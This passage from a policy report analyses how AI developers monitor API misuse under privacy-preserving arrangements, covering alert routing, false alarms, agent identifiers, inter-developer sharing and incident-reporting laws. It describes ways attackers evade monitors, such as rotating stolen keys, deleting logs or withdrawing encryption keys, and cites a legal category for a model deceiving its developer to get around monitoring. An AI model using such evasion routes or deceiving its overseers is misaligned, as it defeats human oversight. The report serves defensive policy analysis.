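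Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the firm could make the same comparison, but the thief could keep working until someone at the firm opened the Safety Case and cancelled the key. If the case arrived at nine on Friday evening and nobody looked until nine on Monday morning, the thief would have another 60 hours. The ShinyHunters theft of login tokens described earlier took only about 34 hours.

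### Does Anthropic get a signal too?

Anthropic probably learns about individual requests that its classifiers flag, but its public documents don't establish whether it also learns about patterns across requests. This matters in the stolen-key case because no individual request raised a flag.

The evidence for the first part is fairly good, because the new system adds to the request-level checks whose results Anthropic already keeps for ZDR customers. Anthropic's December documentation also lists the two-year exception for flagged text under a heading that says it applies "regardless of arrangement", which is hard to reconcile with the promise to keep no copies once the text reaches the customer. The exception may apply only to text that request-level classifiers flag, but a bank that joins should ask Anthropic to confirm this in writing.

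The September announcement says only that flags for patterns across requests "go directly to the customer". Sending Anthropic a category and severity too would be technically easy, since Anthropic runs the detection for customers of its own platform. Anthropic may have decided against this, or it may not have described everything it receives.

Anthropic's access programme for cybersecurity work weakly suggests that someone other than the customer learns something. Anthropic requires all participants to allow data retention to help monitor misuse, and those who use Bedrock must have Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The Bedrock requirement would be strange if only the participants Anthropic wanted to monitor saw the flags. But Amazon runs the safeguards on Bedrock, so any signal might reach Amazon and not Anthropic.

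ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces a clause that lets Anthropic throttle, suspend or terminate a customer's access "if we learn" that the customer has broken Anthropic's usage policy. If only the customer receives the flag, Anthropic may never learn of the violation.

### What the customer pays and gives up

Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, and storing the text would cost the invoice firm less than a dollar a month at typical cloud prices. The firm would accumulate 3.6 billion tokens in 30 days, which is about 15 gigabytes at roughly four bytes a token. The firm would pay more, around $40 a month, if Anthropic's software copied the whole store out once a day at about nine cents a gigabyte.

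Staff are likely to cost far more than either. Neither company's announcement gives a false-alarm rate, but the experimental cross-account monitor described earlier wrongly stopped 1.47% of harmless conversations. At that rate, a bank whose agents ran 100,000 sessions a day would get about 1,470 false alarms. If each took ten minutes to check, the bank would need about 31 full-time staff. A commercial system would have to be much more accurate to be usable, but even ten alarms a day would burden a small firm with no security team.

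The records can also create legal work. OpenAI held the text that *The New York Times* wanted preserved, so the newspaper could ask a court to make OpenAI preserve it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has said whether a lawsuit against the developer could reach logs on a customer's servers. Someone suing the customer could presumably also ask for those logs, so a firm that chose ZDR to have fewer records would have another set to protect.

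According to Anthropic, customers under the arrangement also can't submit new batches or run sessions in Managed Agents, its hosted agent service. The exception that lets ZDR customers use self-hosted Managed Agents applies only to the older arrangement, Legacy ZDR. Customers that only turn off human review by Anthropic can't use batches or Managed Agents either. These customers therefore have to run their agents in ways that show Anthropic less about how the steps fit together.

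A customer-managed key also disables structured outputs on the most capable models. This feature makes a model's replies follow a fixed format and includes a strict mode for tool calls. A customer whose agent relies on it would have to add checks for badly formed calls or give up the key.

Like Legacy ZDR, the arrangement does not cover other features, including code execution and file storage, so a firm that uses them may not have every record in its own storage.

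### When the customer can't be trusted

If the customer is the attacker, a system that alerts only the customer warns only the attacker, who learns which activity set off the alarm and can try again more carefully.

OpenAI partly addresses this because it receives its own signal and can suspend the account. But it also sends the customer a full alert, so a dishonest customer would still learn something about how the detector works. Anthropic doesn't address the problem in its announcement. Its main protection seems to be approving each customer first, which should exclude most criminals but not a dishonest client of an approved company. Anthropic is working to support products that other companies build on Claude, but it hasn't said whether the flags would go to the product's maker or to the maker's clients. If they went to the client, the invoice firm might never learn that a client's employee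 was misusing its agent.

An honest customer that ignores its alerts is probably a more common problem. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't set a deadline for reviewing a Safety Case or say what it would do if a customer left Safety Cases unopened. OpenAI can act on its signal without waiting for the customer.

A dishonest customer could also delete its records, and so could a thief who had stolen the password to its cloud account as well as its API key. With ordinary 30-day storage, neither could delete the developer's copy. Cloud companies sell storage that prevents anyone from deleting files for a set period, which would help, but neither developer mentions requiring customers to use it.

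Withdrawing the encryption key has much the same effect as deleting the records. Anthropic's *Configure AWS KMS for CMEK*, a setup guide for its general customer-managed key feature, warns that Anthropic cannot recover data if the customer's key is deleted or disabled. A bank that suspected a break-in might reasonably withdraw its key, which would stop the monitoring when it was most useful.

Anthropic could respond by refusing requests from a customer whose records had become unreadable, which would give customers a strong reason to keep the monitoring working. Anthropic's API already refuses requests to Fable 5 from organisations whose retention settings don't meet its rules. It isn't clear whether that check also detects a withdrawn key or missing files.

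### Misuse that spans several customers

Storing each customer's records separately makes it harder to detect attackers like GTG-50029, the hacktivist who rotated requests among API keys stolen from unrelated owners. Each owner's records would contain only a small part of the campaign, so a detector that searched one store at a time would be unlikely to find it.

Anthropic argued in September that effective detection requires connecting data "across time and accounts", and OpenAI says it wants to catch coordination across accounts. Neither explains how its software would connect accounts that belong to different customers. Comparing several accounts at one bank is easier, because the bank could keep all their records together.

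OpenAI would have a little more information. If six customers triggered the same severe category in one week, it could ask them all whether someone had stolen an API key. But all six might have been running security tests, and the category and severity wouldn't show whether their activity was related.

Fingerprints like those Microsoft's researchers tested could help because software could compare them centrally without collecting the text. Each customer would have to let a little more information leave its storage than OpenAI has promised to take. Developers can still look for shared network addresses and similar sign-ups, though people using stolen keys leave fewer of these clues.

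### False alarms that the developer can't check

Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI may have to decide whether to suspend a customer without seeing what the customer did. Suppose a bank's security team uses an agent to test the bank's own systems, and the software reports a severe cyberattack. OpenAI would see the same category and severity whether this was a test or a real attack.

OpenAI replies that the customer can appeal and choose to share relevant information. This may work well when the customer can send a contract for the security test or a few harmless prompts. It works less well for a law firm that would have to reveal a client's privileged documents to regain access. Sharing is voluntary in principle, but a firm that depends on its agents might feel it had little choice.

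Anthropic avoids this by letting the customer decide whether the alarm was real. The customer knows more about its own work, so it should usually be right. But a dishonest customer can call any alarm false, and Anthropic has no text to check that claim against.

The arrangement also makes it harder for Anthropic to improve its detector. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic won't use the stored information to train models or classifiers, so it loses most of the help with false alarms that it expected from its 30-day rule. Customers could still report false alarms, perhaps with an invented example instead of the real text.

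### Hiding text from the machine's operator

In both systems, the developer's software may still be able to read text that the developer promises its staff can't. The DeepLearning.AI article stresses this difference, because software has to decrypt text before searching it. While the text is decrypted, someone who controls the machine could in principle copy it.

Confidential computing can reduce this risk by running a program in a protected part of a computer's memory that the computer's owner can't read. A related technique, remote attestation, lets the hardware produce a signed statement identifying the program it is running. A customer's key service could check this statement and release the key only to an approved misuse detector. If that detector could output only a category and a severity, the text would stay hidden from OpenAI even on its own machines.

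In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that these techniques can give stronger guarantees than policy alone and can be audited. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds private infrastructure, so the talk shows that the company is interested in them. But neither OpenAI's August preview nor Anthropic's September announcement mentions confidential computing.

Tetali also lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. For example, if OpenAI changed its detector to catch a newly discovered kind of attack, the hardware would report a different program, and every customer's key service would have to approve it before monitoring could continue. Customers could approve updates automatically, but then they would be trusting OpenAI again.

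Attestation also shows only which program ran, so someone has to inspect the code to check that the program is accurate and has no hidden way to leak text. If OpenAI published the code, attackers could practise against it, so it would probably be better to have an outside auditor inspect it and keep the details confidential.

### What outsiders have tested

As of September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. In August, The Next Web also noted that outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's central claim until the white paper came out. Anthropic had published a white paper about its original 30-day storage, linked from its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, but that paper covers records that Anthropic holds.

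The experiments described earlier give some reason to think the basic method can work. But the researchers tested their own detectors on simulated attacks, so their results don't show how often either company's system would catch a real thief or raise a false alarm.

Customers in Anthropic's beta could begin to test this. With Anthropic's permission, a bank could act out the stolen-key case in a test account, using sessions on days 1, 5 and 10, and record whether a Safety Case appeared and how quickly its staff responded. It could then repeat the test with longer gaps between sessions to estimate the length of the window. Even a few published results would be better evidence than the customer endorsements in Anthropic's September announcement, which appeared almost 12 weeks before the public beta began.

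## Sharing information between developers, customers and authorities

Even if the first developer in the invoice job kept every prompt forever, it would have only 33 of the 40 requests, because the other seven went to a rival. Real attackers also divide their work between companies, as the hacker who broke into Mexican government agencies did. Storing more text at one company doesn't solve this, so either the companies have to connect their records or a customer that sees the whole job has to pass on what it knows.

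### Identifiers for end users

An API key identifies the customer but not the people who use the customer's product. OpenAI therefore lets customers add a safety identifier, a string of characters that stands for one end user, to each request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing the person's username or email address, which turns it into a scrambled code. For people who haven't logged in, the customer can send a session ID instead. Anthropic's API has a similar optional field, user_id, and Anthropic asks customers not to put names or email addresses in it.

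With these identifiers, OpenAI can tell whether 20 suspicious requests came from one person or from 20 of the customer's users, and it can block one person without blocking the rest. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system, introduced with GPT-5, that currently looks for risky biology and chemistry. If a customer's account repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI warns the customer. If the requests continue, it cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model, usually after seven days. This gives customers a good reason to send identifiers, even though OpenAI doesn't require them.

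The system depends on the customer being honest and careful. OpenAI can't check that an identifier belongs to a real person, so a dishonest customer could invent a new one for every request. A blocked user can also come back under a new account unless the customer prevents it. Someone with a stolen API key could send an innocent user's identifier and get that user blocked. OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual identifier.

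Hashing also protects privacy less than it seems to, because anyone with a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for matches. If every customer hashed addresses the same way, a person would have the same identifier in every product built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI could then follow that person from a legal advice service to a health app. This would help it find an attacker who used several products, but it would also help a government watch a dissident. A customer can prevent this tracking by adding a secret value to each address before hashing it, but then OpenAI can't link the attacker's accounts either.

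Routers complicate information sharing further. According to OpenRouter's *User tracking*, the company hashes its customers' identifiers before passing them on to developers. An account's requests without an identifier all share one identity, so one user's misuse can get everyone on the account blocked.

### Identifiers and logs for agents

An end-user identifier shows who was using a product, but not which agent did the work. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Other parties could use it to look up information about the system, such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also led by Chan, adds ways to tie an agent's actions to the verified identity of a person or company.

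In the invoice job, the firm's software could create an identifier at step 1 and attach it to all 40 requests and to the final installation. The two developers could then compare identifiers and discover that they had worked on the same job. If the agent damaged someone else's system, the victim could quote the identifier in a complaint, and a developer that had recorded it could find the session.

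Identifiers would work only if customers created them, developers recorded them, and websites and other services asked for them. Services have the most power to start this. A bank, for example, could refuse payments from agents that don't identify themselves, which would force honest companies to adopt identifiers. An attacker could still omit the identifier and pretend to be a person, or copy another agent's. A digital signature would make copying harder by letting the bank check that a particular company issued the identifier for that agent, but it wouldn't help if someone had stolen the company's signing key.

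Chan and colleagues' *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) also considers activity logs, which record an agent's inputs and actions. A log on the customer's side could include the installation on the client's live system, which neither developer sees. Anthropic has a similar tool for its own products, the Compliance API, which covers transcripts of Claude Code sessions on users' machines. These transcripts are kept for six years by default, but the API doesn't capture sessions under zero data retention (ZDR).

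A six-year log of an employee's requests to an agent would be useful to an investigator, but also to an employer looking for a reason to fire that employee. Chan and colleagues discuss the risks to privacy and of concentrating power. Customers could reduce both risks by keeping their own logs and giving investigators only the entries for one identifier. A dishonest customer could alter those entries before handing them over. Regularly sending a hash of the log to an outside party would make later changes detectable without revealing the log's contents, but it wouldn't reveal actions that the customer never logged.

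### What developers tell each other

Developers already share some findings, although the public evidence is mostly about attack methods rather than particular accounts. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported in March 2025 that all the members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models (such as jailbreaks), threats, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

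Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines "threats" narrowly, as threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them. This definition would cover someone using a stolen API key but might not cover a paying customer whose agent breaks into a hospital's systems. Members could presumably still share any jailbreak that customer used.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all related to safety and security. They include profiling attackers and improving systems that detect misuse, so a member could use another member's findings to search its own traffic.

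It is hard to tell how often members do this. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* says that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, but it gives no numbers and doesn't describe a case in which two members found they had the same attacker. The Forum wants to include other leading AI companies, starting with a pilot. Until it does, an attacker can avoid this channel by using a non-member's model for part of the work.

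The Forum's members have found it easier to cooperate when they are the victims. On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced that they would share information through the Forum about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. These distillation campaigns use thousands of accounts and leave plenty of metadata, which developers could compare without exchanging prompts.

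Direct tips have produced the clearest results. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya, and OpenAI disabled the account behind the SesameOp malware after Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI. These cases show that a specific warning can reveal something the recipient had missed, though they aren't evidence that the companies routinely compare suspicious accounts.

### Warnings to victims and the public

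Published indicators can reach companies that don't belong to a sharing group. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic named the malware that GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, used on Windows, Android and iPhones. It also published a web address that a criminal had registered to imitate the French national police. Other organisations can search their own records for both.

Such indicators may not stay useful for long. GTG-20006's agents kept rebuilding its malware, so a fingerprint of one file could soon be out of date. Public reports are also slow. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven threat reports that OpenAI published between February 2024 and June 2025, about one every two to three months. The ShinyHunters theft of login tokens took less than two days, so only a direct warning could have reached the victims in time.

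Anthropic notified the organisations affected by GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign. But a developer may not know everyone it should warn. In one ShinyHunters attack, the criminals broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Anthropic could warn the supplier, but might need its help to identify and reach those customers.

### What stops developers from sharing more

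A developer can't just send a customer's prompts to a rival. It has promised the customer confidentiality, privacy laws restrict new uses of personal data, and if the customer has zero data retention, the text may no longer exist. Even sharing a customer's name can be a problem, because a rival would learn, for example, that a particular bank buys Claude. Competitors that agreed on which customers to refuse could face accusations of collusion. The Forum says it designed its legal and technical arrangements to comply with antitrust law and protect members' intellectual property.

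Developers can still exchange network addresses, attack methods and perhaps prompt fingerprints like those Microsoft's researchers tested. If an attacker uses two developers' models through the same proxy, the proxy's network address might be enough for both developers to start an investigation. The address would be much less useful against someone who rents new proxies for each developer.

Fear of legal consequences can discourage even this sharing. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum warned that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies expect it to expose them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. The Forum's members have an interest in light regulation, but the concern is reasonable because a company that reports a weakness in its own safeguards creates evidence against itself.

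Plans for broader channels have moved slowly. President Trump's AI Action Plan asked three parts of the US government to set up a centre for sharing information about AI security threats, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In February 2026, an official told reporters that discussions were continuing and he didn't know when they would finish, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In August, an industry group linked to the chipmaker Nvidia announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026).

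In July 2026, Rebecca Hersman proposed a more ambitious arrangement in War on the Rocks, an "AI Threat Fusion Center" that would combine companies' data with government intelligence, some of it classified. This could help a developer recognise a weapons programme that looks like ordinary research. It would also let the government see more of private AI use, so customers would need to know what the companies were handing over.

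### What the law requires

Sharing through the Forum is voluntary, but some laws require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These laws differ in how much a developer has to look for incidents in its customers' deployments.

| Law | Must the developer look? | When it must report | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only as far as its own published safety framework commits it to | Within 15 days of discovering an incident | Reports are exempt from public-records requests |
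| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only as far as its own published safety framework commits it to | Within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | Reports are exempt from public-records requests |
| EU AI Act, for the most advanced models | Yes, it must keep track of relevant information, and the code of practice adds continuous monitoring | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office must follow the Act's confidentiality rules |

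Both state laws also require developers to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if they discover an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that trained a very capable model with fewer operations might not have to report incidents involving it.

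The law covers four categories of incident, and the threshold for most of them is high. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have acted in a specified way, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The second and third categories require a death or injury, after either a theft of the model's weights or a loss of control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

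Probably none of the attacks in developers' threat reports would clearly qualify. People chose GTG-1002's targets and approved its main steps, so a developer could argue that the campaign had meaningful human oversight even if it had caused $1 billion in damage. An invoice agent that deleted a client's records would be far from qualifying.

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify critical safety incidents. California can fine them up to $1 million for each violation if they don't follow it. The law doesn't order developers to search their customers' traffic, so the state can enforce API monitoring only as far as a developer's framework promises it.

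An attack may also go unreported when only the customer receives an alert. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, for example, a bank might learn of an attack that Anthropic never discovers. SB 53 doesn't require the bank to report it, although any member of the public may do so.

The reports need to include little customer data. They must give the date, a short description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Officials may pass reports on to other parts of government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The law excludes harm from lawful federal activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so the reports are unlikely to reveal much about the Pentagon's use of Claude.

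New York's law uses nearly the same definitions. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 72 hours can start once a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't reached a final conclusion.

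A warning from another developer could also start the legal deadline. The Forum wants lawmakers to avoid this, because companies might share less if each tip could create a legal duty. The threshold for harm is so high that this problem should be rare, but it could arise when developers most need to talk to each other.

In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York's governor wrote that if an unaffiliated company has modified a model, the developer's report may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. The RAISE Act also lets a large developer argue that someone else, such as a customer, was responsible for harm.

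### The European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further than the two state laws. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws.

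Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Its safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, warns that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer hears of it. Developers that sign the code therefore agree to record relevant information before anything goes wrong. This reasoning resembles Anthropic's argument for keeping text for 30 days, but the warning doesn't specify a storage period or require developers to keep every prompt.

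Signatories also agree to monitor their models continuously after release. The code's examples include collecting users' feedback, providing incident report forms and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Developers have considerable freedom to choose their methods, and could rely heavily on ones that don't use customers' prompts. The chapter applies to models, not to the systems that customers build with them, but it encourages developers to cooperate with those customers, possibly through agreements to share information.

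According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models and fine developers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, that would be €1.5 billion, so a developer could be fined much more in Europe than in California.

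Separate EU rules will apply to the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as an agent that screens job applicants. The provider will often be the developer's customer. It will have to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and, where relevant, on how it interacts with other AI systems, as the law firm CMS explains. The duty therefore falls on a company that can see work divided between several developers' models. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, exempts the sensitive operational data of police forces and other law enforcement authorities that use such systems.

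These providers will also have to report serious incidents, including those that kill or seriously harm a single person, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. But the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms. Even then, the invoice firm's agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so these rules wouldn't require the firm to monitor it or to report that it had deleted a client's records.
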